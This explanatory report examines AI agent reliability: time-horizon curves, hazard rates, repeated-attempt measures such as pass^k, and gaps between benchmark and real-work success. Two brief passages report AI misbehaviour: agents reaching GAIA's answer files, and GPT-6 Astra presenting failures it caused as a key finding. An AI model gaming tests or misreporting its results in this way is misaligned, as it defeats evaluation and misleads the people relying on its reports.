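In a two-group example, half of the tasks at every length are easy and half are hard. The agent's half-life is eight hours on the easy tasks and one hour on the hard ones, and its hazard rate is constant within each task.

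| Human time | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Average success | Two attempts both succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 92% | 50% | 71% | 55% |
| 2 hours | 84% | 25% | 55% | 38% |
| 4 hours | 71% | 6% | 38% | 25% |
| 8 hours | 50% | 0.4% | 25% | 13% |

The average success rate falls by 29 percent over the first hour of task length, by 23 percent over the second and by only 9 percent over the eighth. The agent's hazard rate does not fall on any task, although the average alone makes it look that way. Hard tasks drop out of the successes early, so the results on long tasks mostly reflect the agent's low hazard rate on easy ones.

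Zhao's proof covers any number of groups. Every log-logistic curve with a slope of 1 or less, and every Weibull curve with κ of 1 or less, is exactly the average of some mixture of constant hazard rates. Hamilton's values below 1 are therefore expected if every task had a constant hazard rate and tasks differed in difficulty. Zhao simulated such a case, fitted a Weibull curve to it and got a κ of 0.53.

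The hazard rate could even rise within every task. In Zhao's model, each task multiplies a shared underlying hazard by its own difficulty, and k describes how the hazard rate changes within a task. The rate is constant when k is 1, rises when k is above 1 and falls when k is below 1. A log-logistic curve with slope β is compatible with any k of at least β. A slope of 0.8 could therefore come from a falling hazard rate (k = 0.8), a constant one (k = 1) or a steeply rising one (k = 2), depending on how difficulty varies across tasks. More data of the same kind would not distinguish these three cases, because they produce identical curves. The slope determines the direction of change only when it is above 1, which requires a rising hazard rate.

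Mixing easy and hard tasks matters to an employer mainly because the combined horizon can understate the horizon for the easy ones. In the two-group example, the 99 percent horizon is about a minute and a half for all tasks together, 7 minutes for the easy tasks and 52 seconds for the hard ones. An employer who could sort the tasks beforehand could give the agent easy tasks more than four times as long as the combined horizon allows and still keep the failure rate within 1 percent. A spread in difficulty similarly lowered Moss's estimates of the 80 percent horizon.

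### What repeated attempts add

The last column of the example, the chance of two successes in a row, contains information that the average success rate lacks. Each entry equals the average success rate one row down, where tasks are twice as long. This is because, when the hazard rate is constant, succeeding twice at one hour is exactly as likely as succeeding once at two hours, whether the task is easy or hard.

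Zhao showed that the factor equals 2^(1/k) in the model above, so it is four if the hazard rate falls with k = 0.5, two if it is constant (k = 1), and about 1.4 if it rises with k = 2. Comparing the two curves therefore gives an estimate of 1/k. An estimate above 1 suggests a falling hazard rate, and one below 1 suggests a rising rate.

Zhao calculated this from METR's raw results for 20 models on Time Horizon 1.1 and 33 on the original suite. No model's 95 percent interval lay entirely above 1 in any of the main analyses, so the repeated attempts do not support the falling hazard rate that convinced Ord.

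Some results instead suggest a rising hazard rate. Zhao looked separately at models with 50 percent horizons of at least 100 minutes. Attempts launched together might share a fault, such as a server problem, and so have the same outcome more often than independent attempts would, which would look like a rising hazard rate. Zhao therefore compared attempts from different batches, started at least an hour apart. All five such models on the original suite then had intervals entirely below 1. GPT-5's estimate was 0.30, with an interval from 0.12 to 0.54, so two successes in a row were about as likely as one success on a task only 1.23 times as long.

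The evidence from Time Horizon 1.1 is weaker. Only five strong models had enough attempts in different batches, and three of them had intervals below 1. When Zhao kept only the tasks that people had timed and used all pairs of attempts, none of the ten strong models had an interval below 1.

These results depend on several assumptions that the data cannot confirm:

- Attempts at the same task are independent once the task's difficulty is fixed, or at least attempts in different batches are.
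- The spread of difficulty is the same for short tasks as for long ones.
- METR's choice of which tasks to run again had nothing to do with how agents performed on them.
- The average success rate follows a log-logistic curve.

The most doubtful assumption, needed to read k as a description of what happens during a task, is that a two-hour task behaves like a one-hour task that continues for another hour. METR's data never include the same task at two lengths. A k above 1 could equally mean that difficulty for AI grows faster than the time humans need, with no errors building up during the task. If an agent either can or can't do each task, repeated attempts always agree and the estimate of 1/k is zero, whatever the order of its mistakes. GPT-5's results near its horizon look rather like this, since about two thirds of tasks had the same outcome on every attempt.

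The dispute about hazard rates therefore leaves the 99 percent horizon about as uncertain as before. Zhao cites a preprint by Pranay Mahendrakar, *Three hazards under one horizon* (2026), which argues that the constant-hazard, step-by-step and log-logistic accounts describe different levels of the same data. According to Mahendrakar, the trend in the 50 percent horizon barely depends on which account is right, but every forecast at high reliability does. The table for the 10-hour agent shows why, since its rows agree exactly at 50 percent but differ by up to 31-fold at 99 percent, or about five doublings of the horizon. Mahendrakar recommends publishing how success varies from task to task over repeated attempts.

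### Experiments that count steps

Another approach is to lengthen a task one step at a time and see where the errors occur. The usual starting point is the formula for compounding errors. If every step succeeds independently with probability p and the agent cannot repair a mistake, it completes N steps with probability p^N. At 99 percent per step, success falls below one half at 69 steps, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes. Turned around, the formula gives the number of steps an agent can complete at success rate s:

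$$N = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

A 100-step task needs 99.3 percent accuracy per step for an even chance of success and 99.99 percent for a 99 percent chance. The error rate per step must therefore fall by a factor of 69, the same factor as in the constant-hazard curve. The formula also has an encouraging side, which Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) emphasized in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. Raising accuracy from 99 to 99.5 percent doubles the length of task the agent can complete, even though the gain looks trivial on a test of single steps.

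Real agents break both assumptions. They can notice and repair mistakes, which raises success above p^N, and their errors are not independent. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) found that reliability fell faster than in proportion to task length, and interpreted this as evidence that errors at different steps are positively correlated, making long tasks much more likely to fail. Correlation alone doesn't have that effect. In a 100-step task with an average error rate of 1 percent per step, independent errors leave 37 percent of runs free of mistakes, but if all the errors fall in the same 1 percent of runs, 99 percent are free of them. Long tasks fail more often than p^N predicts only if the error rate rises during the task.

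#### Lengthening the same task

Sinha and colleagues tested how reliably models carry out instructions over many turns. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no knowledge or planning, so any error was a failure to carry out instructions. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But the chance that Qwen3-32B, the best of the models that answered without reasoning first, had made no errors fell below 50 percent within 15 turns, and accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on.

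To find out why, the researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers. With a fully correct history, accuracy at turn 100 was still somewhat below its starting level in the smaller models, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy fell further as the researchers inserted more wrong answers. They called this effect self-conditioning, meaning that a model becomes more likely to make mistakes when its history contains its own earlier ones. Larger size reduced the harm from length but not from earlier mistakes.

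Because the task stayed the same and the researchers controlled the errors, a mixture of easy and hard tasks cannot explain this result. It is direct evidence of a hazard rate that rises after mistakes. But the effect disappeared in the thinking versions of the Qwen3 models, which reason at length before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer was wrong. Current agents mostly use such models, so self-conditioning may explain few of their failures on long tasks.

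The thinking models could also carry out far longer chains. In a version of the task that required adding up many numbers in a single turn, GPT-5 completed 2,176 steps with a success rate of at least 80 percent, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If GPT-5's error rate was the same at every step, it was about one in 10,000, and the model could complete about 98 steps with 99 percent success. The study did not test that, and adding up numbers from a list leaves out most of what makes agents' work difficult. Sinha and colleagues consider success on their task necessary but not sufficient for success on long real tasks.

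#### Scoring each kind of step

Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, scored the parts of each step separately. A small model, Qwen3-8B without thinking, processed a ledger of 400 records. For each record, it had to update a counter, copy a code, add two numbers, and report whether the code had appeared before. Serval measured the hazard rate of each part directly because the share of error-free runs shrinks whether the error rate is constant or rising, so it can't distinguish the two.

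The hazard rate for recognizing duplicates rose from 0.19 percent per step before step 200 to 1.1 percent after it, and a second machine gave almost the same figures. The counter never failed in 8,000 steps on either machine. Errors in copying and adding stayed between 0.37 and 0.49 percent per step on the first machine, though a moderate increase is still possible.

The hazard rate rose because the later steps were harder, much as difficulty might grow faster than human time in METR's tasks. The rise in duplicate errors therefore does not mean that the model's ability declined during the run. The misses came mainly from records that had first appeared 150 or 300 steps earlier, which can only happen late in the run. The model missed records repeated after 5 or 40 steps no more often late in the run than early. False alarms on new codes rose from one before step 200 to 39 after it, as the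 number of codes to remember grew.

Small changes to the set-up could outweigh all of this. When Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before every record, the perfect counter failed in all 20 runs on both machines. Zero errors in 8,000 steps is evidence of a very high success rate, but only under the conditions of the test.

#### Success at different numbers of steps

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) covered more models and tasks, with nine models and 10,664 runs. Mittal compared how well three shapes fitted each combination of model and task: errors compounding at a constant rate, a sudden threshold and a straight line. Constant compounding fitted best in 28 of 36 cases, which at first sight supports Ord's original idea.

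Other results in the study do not fit a constant error rate. Averaged over long runs, accuracy per step fell from 58 percent in the first third to 44 percent in the last, and agents rarely recovered from a first mistake. On the task closest to agents' real work, the model had to follow a hidden chain by making its own tool calls. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded every time with two or four steps and 87 percent of the time with eight. Extrapolating from these results at a constant error rate would predict 76 percent at 16 steps, but the model succeeded only 13 percent of the time.

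Mittal's projections also show how averages can mislead. The study reports a mean reliability of 61 percent per step and projects 42 percent success at eight steps, but 0.61 to the eighth power is 2 percent. The projections probably average over models and tasks with very different reliabilities. That would also explain why they fall only slowly, to 24 percent at 100 steps, since the most reliable cases account for more of the remaining successes as tasks get longer. The results don't show how reliable current agents are, because all the tasks were artificial and the models, which included GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, were old or small by late 2026 standards.

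Evidence from more realistic work is harder to interpret. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that when GPT-4 edited code using SWE-agent, 90.5 percent of its edits eventually succeeded, but only 57.2 percent did after a failed edit. A failed edit may have made the next attempt worse, or failures may have been more common in difficult files. Distinguishing these explanations requires an experiment that inserts errors into otherwise identical runs, as Sinha and colleagues did.

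*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, concludes that independent compounding is a useful baseline but not an established law. It reports that runs tend either to go well or to fail completely, and that researchers can't yet predict which. Serval's largest model, Qwen3-32B, showed a similar pattern, with five of 20 runs failing within 25 steps and six running for 400 steps without failing. If this pattern holds for real tasks, a smooth curve fitted to the average will poorly predict the rare failures that determine whether an agent reaches 99 percent.

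### Using an extrapolated horizon

Any horizon above 80 percent should be given as a range that covers the different curves and plausible slopes. A single figure such as "two minutes at 99 percent" hides a choice of curve and slope that the data cannot justify. For the agent with a 10-hour horizon, the range is 15 to 91 minutes at 90 percent and 17 seconds to 9 minutes at 99 percent. The 90 percent range is wide, but it still shows that a four-hour task is too long for 90 percent success on every curve. The 99 percent range mostly shows that the horizon at that level is unknown.

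Extrapolation should also stop at the highest success rate that tests on short tasks can support. Thirty different short tasks without a failure support a rate of about 90 percent, and 300 support 99 percent. An employer who wants to hand over five-minute tasks at 99 percent reliability can test this directly, and more easily than METR could, because the tasks only need to represent one kind of work. The employer would collect 300 different examples, run the agent once on each and check the results. If the agent fails on three, the observed rate is 99 percent, but the true rate could be anywhere from 97.1 to 99.8 percent. Supporting a rate of 99.9 percent would require about 3,000 examples without a failure, and an answer key with fewer mistakes than the agent makes.

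## Finding out whether an agent fails the same tasks every time

An agent with an average success rate of 50 percent may have an even chance of solving every task, or it may always solve half the tasks and never solve the other half. In both cases, the agent passes about half the tasks when each is run once, so telling the cases apart requires running the same tasks again.

| | Erratic agent | Consistent agent |
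|---|---|---|
| One attempt succeeds | 50% | 50% |
| At least one of three attempts succeeds | 87.5% | 50% |
| All three attempts succeed | 12.5% | 50% |

Retrying helps the erratic agent a great deal, since all three attempts fail only one time in eight, but it doesn't help the consistent agent, which fails the same tasks every time.

The consistent agent can still be the safer one to use. If an employer can tell beforehand which tasks it solves, the agent can do those without failing and people can do the rest. Sorting doesn't help with the erratic agent, which has the same chance of success on every task. But the sorting has to be accurate. Suppose the employer correctly identifies 90 percent of the tasks the agent can solve and 90 percent of those it can't. Out of 100 tasks, the agent then receives 45 that it always solves and 5 that it never solves, so it fails on 10 percent of its work.

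### pass@k and pass^k

Two measures describe repeated attempts at the same task. The probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is pass@k, and the probability that all k succeed is pass^k. If p is the agent's chance of success on a particular task and its attempts are independent, then averaging over tasks gives

$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}\left[1-(1-p)^k\right], \qquad \text{pass}^k = \mathbb{E}\left[p^k\right]$$

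Averaging the success rate across tasks before applying these formulas treats every agent as erratic. When p varies between tasks, this overstates pass@k and understates pass^k.

Nobody knows p exactly, so both measures have to come from the runs. For a task with c successes in n runs, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* gives the usual unbiased estimators:

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \widehat{\text{pass}^k} = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

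Counting groups of k runs gives estimates of pass^k, the chance that all k succeed, and pass@k, the chance that at least one does. Six runs form 15 pairs. If four of the six succeeded, both runs succeeded in 6 of the pairs and at least one did in 14, so the estimates are 40 percent for pass^2 and 93 percent for pass@2. Squaring the observed success rate would give 44 percent for pass^2, but that method overestimates on average. For a task with a 50 percent chance of success and only two runs, its estimates average 37.5 percent, while the true value is 25 percent.

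The estimators work only for k up to n, and every run has to start from the same state. If the first attempt has already refunded the wrong amount to a customer, the second starts from a different state.

Pass@k suits work where someone can pick out a good result, such as code with thorough tests, while pass^k suits work where the same task recurs and every result is used. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an airline's agent that approves a refund request on three of five attempts and denies the identical request on the other two. *StructureClaw* (2026), a structural engineering benchmark, leaves out pass@3 because it would measure a retry policy rather than an agent's reliability over all its recorded runs, including the failed ones.

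Neither measure suits a stream of different tasks. If an agent with a 50 percent average success rate gets ten new tasks picked at random, the chance that it succeeds at all ten is 0.1 percent, whether it is erratic or consistent. The consistent agent's pass^10 of 50 percent applies only to ten attempts at one task.

### How often METR's repeated runs agree

Real agents fall between the two extremes. On METR's tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 solved about a third every time, about a third some of the time and about a third never. If every run had been a coin toss, all six runs would have had the same outcome on only 3 percent of tasks, rather than on about two thirds of them.

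"Always" means on every one of the few runs that METR made. An agent with a 90 percent chance of solving a task passes six runs in a row 53 percent of the time. Passing six out of six shows, with 95 percent confidence, only that the agent's success rate on that task is above 61 percent. With more runs, GPT-5 would probably fail at least once on some of the tasks it "always" solved.

Across METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian found that 83 percent of the sets of runs by one agent on one task were either all successes or all failures. The fitted success curves predicted about 60 percent if runs were independent. The prediction is already that high because many tasks are so far above or below an agent's horizon that the outcome is nearly certain.

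Part of the extra agreement comes from tasks that take people equally long but differ in difficulty for AI in general. Agents may also differ in which tasks are hard for them, for example if only one handles a certain file format badly.

Shared server faults could increase agreement between runs launched together. Zhao found no clear sign of this, but the test would usually miss a small effect.

Agreement between runs also affects how much a stricter success requirement shortens the horizon. According to Zhao, *The reliability gap*, an October 2026 preprint by Alfredo Agustín Merlet Echavarría, calculates the task length at which agents have a 50 percent chance of succeeding on all four of four attempts. Averaged over models, this length was shorter than the ordinary 50 percent horizon by a factor of 2.33 on METR's original suite and 2.39 on Time Horizon 1.1.

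If an agent found all tasks of the same length equally hard, it would have a 50 percent chance of succeeding four times in a row only at a length where single runs succeed 84 percent of the time. On a success curve with a slope of 0.8, that length is one-eighth of the 50 percent horizon. If the agent instead always solved some tasks and always failed the rest, requiring four successes would not shorten the horizon.

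An agent with a 50 percent horizon of 10 hours and the average ratio has an even chance of succeeding four times in a row on a task of about 4 hours 15 minutes. With the same slope, its average success rate at that length is about two thirds, which would give four straight successes only 20 percent of the time if all the tasks were equally hard. The agent can therefore do a sizeable group of four-hour tasks dependably, but the average doesn't show which ones.

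### What retrying can achieve

Retries quickly become less useful for an agent like GPT-5. Suppose it always solves a third of the tasks, never solves another third, and has an even chance on each of the rest. Its first attempt succeeds half the time. After one failure, the task is more likely to be one it never solves, so the second attempt succeeds only 17 percent of the time. A third attempt, after two failures, succeeds 10 percent of the time, and a fourth, after three, 6 percent. Allowing three attempts raises the overall success rate from 50 to 62.5 percent, and further attempts can't raise it above 67 percent.

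These figures also assume that the check never makes mistakes. If it does, retrying can do harm. Suppose a check accepts every good result but also accepts one faulty result in ten, at random, and the employer retries until the check accepts a result or the allowed attempts run out. With the erratic agent, 91 percent of accepted results are good, however many attempts the employer allows. With the consistent agent, each retry on a task it always fails is another chance for the check to accept a faulty result, so the share falls from 91 percent with one attempt to 79 percent with three and 61 percent with ten.

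A sensible limit on retries depends on how an agent's failures are spread across tasks, as well as on what they cost. After two or three failures, it probably makes more sense to give the task to a person or a different agent. A different agent helps only if it fails on different tasks, which the employer would have to test.

### Whether agents are becoming more consistent

The pass^k measure comes from τ-bench, a benchmark that Yao and colleagues published in 2024. In its simulated customer service tasks, an agent talks to a user and changes records in a database. *Beyond pass@1* cites the benchmark's best-known result, that GPT-4o succeeded on 61 percent of single attempts at retail tasks but succeeded on all eight attempts only 25 percent of the time.

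People usually cite the drop from 61 percent success on one attempt to 25 percent on eight in a row as evidence of unreliability, and it is for a shop that has to treat customers alike. But an agent with a 61 percent chance on every task would succeed eight times in a row only 2 percent of the time, so the agent's chance of success probably differs between tasks. For example, both figures would fit an agent that always solved a quarter of the tasks and had a 48 percent chance on each of the others.

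*Beyond pass@1* aimed to measure how consistency changes with task length. It ran ten open-weight models three times each on 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing. Its main results are average success rates, which fell from 76 percent on tasks of up to five minutes to 52 percent on tasks of two hours or more. These averages do not show how often all three runs of a task succeeded.

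The paper also reports a "variance amplification factor", which divides the variance in success on tasks over 30 minutes by the variance on shorter ones. The factor was about 2.4 to 2.6 for the four strongest models, and the paper recommends choosing models that score high on both this factor and long tasks. But the variance of pass-or-fail results is roughly p(1 − p), where p is the average success rate, so the average success rates nearly determine the factor. GLM-4.5 Air's averages of 91 and 73 percent imply a factor of 2.35, and the paper reports 2.37. For Qwen3 32B, the implied and reported factors are both 1.26. The factor therefore gives almost no information about whether a model repeats its successes, and it is a poor reason to choose one.

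Rabanser and colleagues measured consistency more directly. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, with five runs per task. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which tests general assistants on web browsing and file handling, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. Where they could, they turned off the models' random choice of words, so the remaining variation came from sources such as rounding errors and server load.

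The paper scores each task as (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of its runs that succeeded, and averages the scores over tasks. With five runs, a task scores 1 if all the outcomes match, 0.36 if they split four to one and 0.04 if they split three to two. Figures from the paper's February preprint are not comparable, because a mistake in the formula gave zero to every task with mixed outcomes.

They concluded that reliability had improved only slightly during two years of rapid gains in accuracy, and that consistency was among the qualities that had improved least. Overall reliability, which also covers robustness and predictability, improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors, according to the same team's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* at Princeton University.

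Like METR's models, the agents in the tracker mostly fail the same tasks each time. Their consistency scores range from 0.55 to 0.87. With five runs per task, this means that two runs of the same task have different outcomes 28 percent of the time at the lowest score and 8 percent at the highest. The agent that scores 0.87 has a 79 percent success rate. If it had the same 79 percent chance of success on every task, it would score about 0.47.

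The score is also a poor way to judge whether consistency has kept up with average success, because agents that fail consistently also score high. The four agents that succeed on about 75 to 80 percent of attempts score 0.81 to 0.87, and the eight with success rates between 44 and 71 percent score 0.55 to 0.73. But the weakest agent, which succeeds 17 percent of the time, scores 0.80. If a series of models improved from 17 to 50 to 80 percent success, its consistency score could easily fall and then rise back to about where it started. This may partly explain the team's finding that small models are often as consistent as large ones.

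Consistency has risen more slowly than average success, but agents may still have gained many tasks that they can do dependably. The share of tasks solved on every run would measure this better, and it can grow while the consistency score stays flat.

### Recognising the good tasks beforehand

An agent's own confidence is a limited guide to which tasks it gets right. Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent for its confidence after every run and measured how often a success had received a higher rating than a failure. Random ratings would score 50 percent and perfect ones 100 percent. The agents in the tracker scored between 54 and 75 percent, with some improvement on τ-bench but little or no improvement on GAIA.

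Recent models have become better at estimating their overall success rate, but telling which tasks they failed is a separate skill. An agent that succeeds on 80 percent of tasks and reports 80 percent confidence on every one is perfectly calibrated, yet its ratings can't be used to separate successes from failures. The agents also gave their ratings after finishing the work, when they knew what had gone wrong. The study did not test whether they could predict success before starting, which is probably harder.

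The employer therefore has to rely on its own records. This is easiest for a task that recurs every week in nearly the same form, because past runs are direct evidence of how the agent will do. For new tasks, the employer needs a feature it can see in advance, such as the type of document or the part of the codebase, that separates the agent's successes from its failures.

An agent can fail even a well-tested task when the wording changes slightly. Rabanser and colleagues had another model rephrase each instruction five ways without changing its meaning, and agents in the tracker kept 76 to 96 percent of their usual success rate. Most infrastructure faults and data format changes reduced success less. Testing with an identical instruction each time therefore makes an agent look more reliable than it will be with customers who each phrase a request differently.

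### Testing an agent on one's own tasks

Testing consistency requires many tasks and several runs of each, but on a fixed budget, more runs per task means fewer tasks. For an agent like GPT-5 near its horizon, running 500 different tasks once each would estimate the average success rate with a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. Running 100 tasks five times each would raise the standard error to 4.3 points, but would also show how much runs of the same task agree. Three runs per task are too few to classify individual tasks, because a task with an even chance of success gives three identical outcomes a quarter of the time, compared with 6 percent of the time for five identical outcomes in five runs.

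A reasonable procedure for one kind of work is the following:

1. Collect about 100 tasks that represent the work, and decide what counts as an acceptable result before running anything. Keep the answers where the agent cannot reach them. The Princeton team found that its agents could get at GAIA's answers in three ways, including through a file in a folder that they could open.
2. Run the agent five times on each task, from the same starting state, and spread the runs over several days so that one server fault doesn't affect all of them. If that costs too much, run every task once and repeat 30 that were picked at random beforehand. Repeating only the failures would never reveal which successes were lucky.
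3. For each run, record the task, the start time, the limits on time and spending, how far the agent got and how the run ended. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also recommends recording the versions of everything involved, including the model, instructions, tools and checks, and the point at which a person steps in.
4. Count a run that times out or returns nothing as a failure, as *StructureClaw* does. Dropping such runs can bias the results. In an early trial for *Beyond pass@1*, three models used up their daily quota after the short tasks and before the long ones, which raised their apparent success rates by up to 15 percent.
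5. Report the average success rate, the shares of tasks that the agent always, sometimes and never solved, and pass@k or pass^k for the number of attempts that the work would involve.
6. Look at the tasks that the agent never solved, because the fault may lie in the test. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks in τ-bench, which is why Rabanser and colleagues used only 26.
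7. Look for a feature that separates the tasks the agent always solved from the others. Among 100 tasks, some feature will seem to work by chance, so test it on new tasks, using at least the 30 that a success rate of 90 percent requires.

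## Checking benchmark horizons against success on real work

Programs score METR's tasks, but a client, manager or colleague usually decides whether paid work is good enough. Agents generally do worse when people judge them. How much worse depends on the kind of work, how good the result has to be, and whether anyone may help the agent during the task, so no single adjustment can convert a benchmark horizon into a horizon for a job.

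### The same work, scored two ways

In August 2025, METR tested how much the scoring method matters by judging the same AI-written code with both automatic tests and human review. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source software projects, and on 38 percent of them its code passed tests written by the projects' own developers. METR's staff then reviewed the code as a project's maintainers would and found none of it ready to use. The code often worked as intended but lacked tests of its own or was poorly written. METR estimated that the code that had passed needed another 20 to 30 minutes of work on average, about a third of the time an experienced developer would need for the whole task, so an employer would have received a useful draft rather than finished work.

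Claude 3.7 Sonnet is now nearly two years old, but the latest models METR tested also had trouble with work that no program can score. Newsroom America reports that they failed to design useful evaluations and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A likely reason, according to the same article, is that companies improve their models largely through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results and is much easier when a program can check them. The tasks that are easiest to put in a benchmark are therefore also the easiest to train on, so progress on them probably overstates progress elsewhere.

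### Epoch AI's test on its own work

The research group Epoch AI tested six leading models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model got its own workspace and Google account, about as much context as a new employee would have, and one attempt with no human help.

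*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65 percent of the criteria that Epoch applies to its employees. Time horizons are based on the success rate across tasks, not the average share of criteria met. Epoch would hand over a task only if the result met all the criteria, and it would have rejected or sent back every piece of work the models produced, so their success rate was zero.

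The missing 35 percent may also be the hardest part. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set their token budget, which limits how much text they can produce, so low that 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. An experiment can be mostly sound and still reach a wrong main conclusion, and a reader who trusted this report would have been worse off than with no report.

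The result was the same for newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two models and four others, and none met Epoch's standard. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra fell short even though they had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

Eleven tasks are too few for a precise success rate. Even zero successes in 11 attempts would be compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true rate of up to 24 percent. Epoch had also removed a basic charting task from the set because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on its first try, and its staff now partly automate that step. A test that drops tasks once agents master them will always show low success. Epoch's result describes only the work its staff still have to do themselves, which is a shrinking share of what they used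 to do.

### Professional and freelance work

Other tests cover more occupations, but their scores measure different things. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) uses tasks based on the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience, in 44 occupations across the nine sectors that contribute most to US output. It compares the models' results with what professionals delivered for the same tasks.

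GDPval's comparisons measure how often judges prefer the AI's work to a professional's, not how often the AI's work is usable. Suppose judges prefer the AI's work in 50 of 100 pairs, and 30 of its other 50 results are unusable. The AI matches the professional on preference, but an employer who used all of its work would have a failure rate of 30 percent. A GDPval score therefore can't substitute for the success rate in a time horizon without a separate count of unusable results.

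The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 real freelance projects from 23 fields, so it is closer to what a buyer of work would want to know. A reader's comment under the post by Hong and colleagues gives results for GPT-5 and other agents of its generation. The best agent automated 2.5 percent of the projects (about six), and GPT-5 automated 1.7 percent (about four). Of the failures, 45.6 percent were below professional standard, and 35.7 percent were incomplete or in an unusable form. Agents have improved a great deal since GPT-5, so today's rates are probably well above these. Still, GPT-5 had a 50 percent horizon of more than two hours on METR's tasks, so two measures of the same model can differ widely.

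Some tests of professional work, such as APEX-Agents, aim to be difficult rather than typical. Investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers wrote its tasks from scratch. Each task comes with a set of files, many of them irrelevant, and a list of grading criteria. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* notes that the reviews included AI-based changes to make the tasks harder, and that it is unclear how much less representative this made them. Hard tasks are good for ranking models, but models will probably succeed less often on them than on an ordinary week's work.

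### Tasks that OpenAI's researchers delegate

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports success rates for work that the company's own researchers gave to coding agents, grouped by the estimated time a person would need for each task. These rates come closer than any of the tests above to a time horizon measured on the job. An AI agent classified the outcomes of the researchers' sessions. OpenAI left out sessions with an uncertain outcome and any point on its chart with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

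In November, OpenAI followed this with *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), which used an updated method and counted only tasks that agents finished without human intervention. EconoTimes reports the figures in *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

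Success roughly doubled on the shorter tasks and nearly tripled on the longer ones. The September report shows that success generally rose on tasks under two hours, but its text gives no percentages. A success curve through the two October figures gives a rough estimate for these tasks. With each band placed at its geometric midpoint (2 hours 50 minutes and 5 hours 39 minutes), the curve has a slope of 0.66 and predicts success on about 63 percent of one-hour tasks and 73 percent of half-hour tasks.

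#### What counts as success

The rule against intervention probably lowers these rates a lot. In the six months before the September report, more than half of the agents' successes on 4 to 8 hour tasks involved at least one intervention by a researcher. If that was still true in October, the 35 percent of tasks that agents finished alone made up less than half of their successes, and their success rate including interventions was above 70 percent. This is only a rough calculation, because OpenAI changed its method in between. Still, an employer whose staff can answer an agent's questions would see a very different success rate from one who wants the agent to work alone. Intervening also takes staff time, and an intervention might be anything from a one-line clarification to rescuing a failing attempt.

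The same distinction reconciles two of OpenAI's reports. In September, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A month later, its agents were completing on their own only about a third of tasks that take 4 to 8 hours. The reports can both be true because the goal allows for human direction and sets no success rate.

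Leaving out uncertain outcomes could bias the rates in either direction. If a third of the sessions were uncertain and 46 percent of the rest succeeded, the overall success rate could be anywhere from 31 to 64 percent. The classifier could also make mistakes, for example by counting code as a success when it ran but was too poor to keep. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that researchers whom OpenAI interviewed complained of "AI slop" and criticized the agents' research judgement.

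#### The changing mix of tasks

OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rise may not be due only to better agents. Success rates also varied widely by type of task. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded without intervention on 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25 percent of those that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs a finished model for its users.

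Suppose a company delegates only these two kinds of work and the agents never improve. If monitoring grows from 10 to 40 percent of the tasks, the average success rate rises from 30 to 47 percent. Something similar may have happened at OpenAI. Its September report shows that researchers used agents more for every kind of work between January and August, with monitoring among the kinds that grew notably.

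The mix of tasks could also have hidden some of the progress. As agents become more capable, researchers trust them with vaguer or harder tasks that would take a person no longer than the old ones. Separating these effects would require giving the March and October agents the same tasks. Without that test, the October rates are better evidence of how often agents succeed at the tasks OpenAI's researchers now delegate than of how fast the agents are improving.

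### Naam's estimate of a 12-minute horizon

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) used these data to argue that benchmark horizons are badly misleading about real work. Naam estimated the 80 percent horizons of agents inside OpenAI and Google and compared them with what benchmarks would predict. For September 1, 2026, the prediction was 26.7 hours, which Naam put at 133 times OpenAI's real horizon and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply real horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

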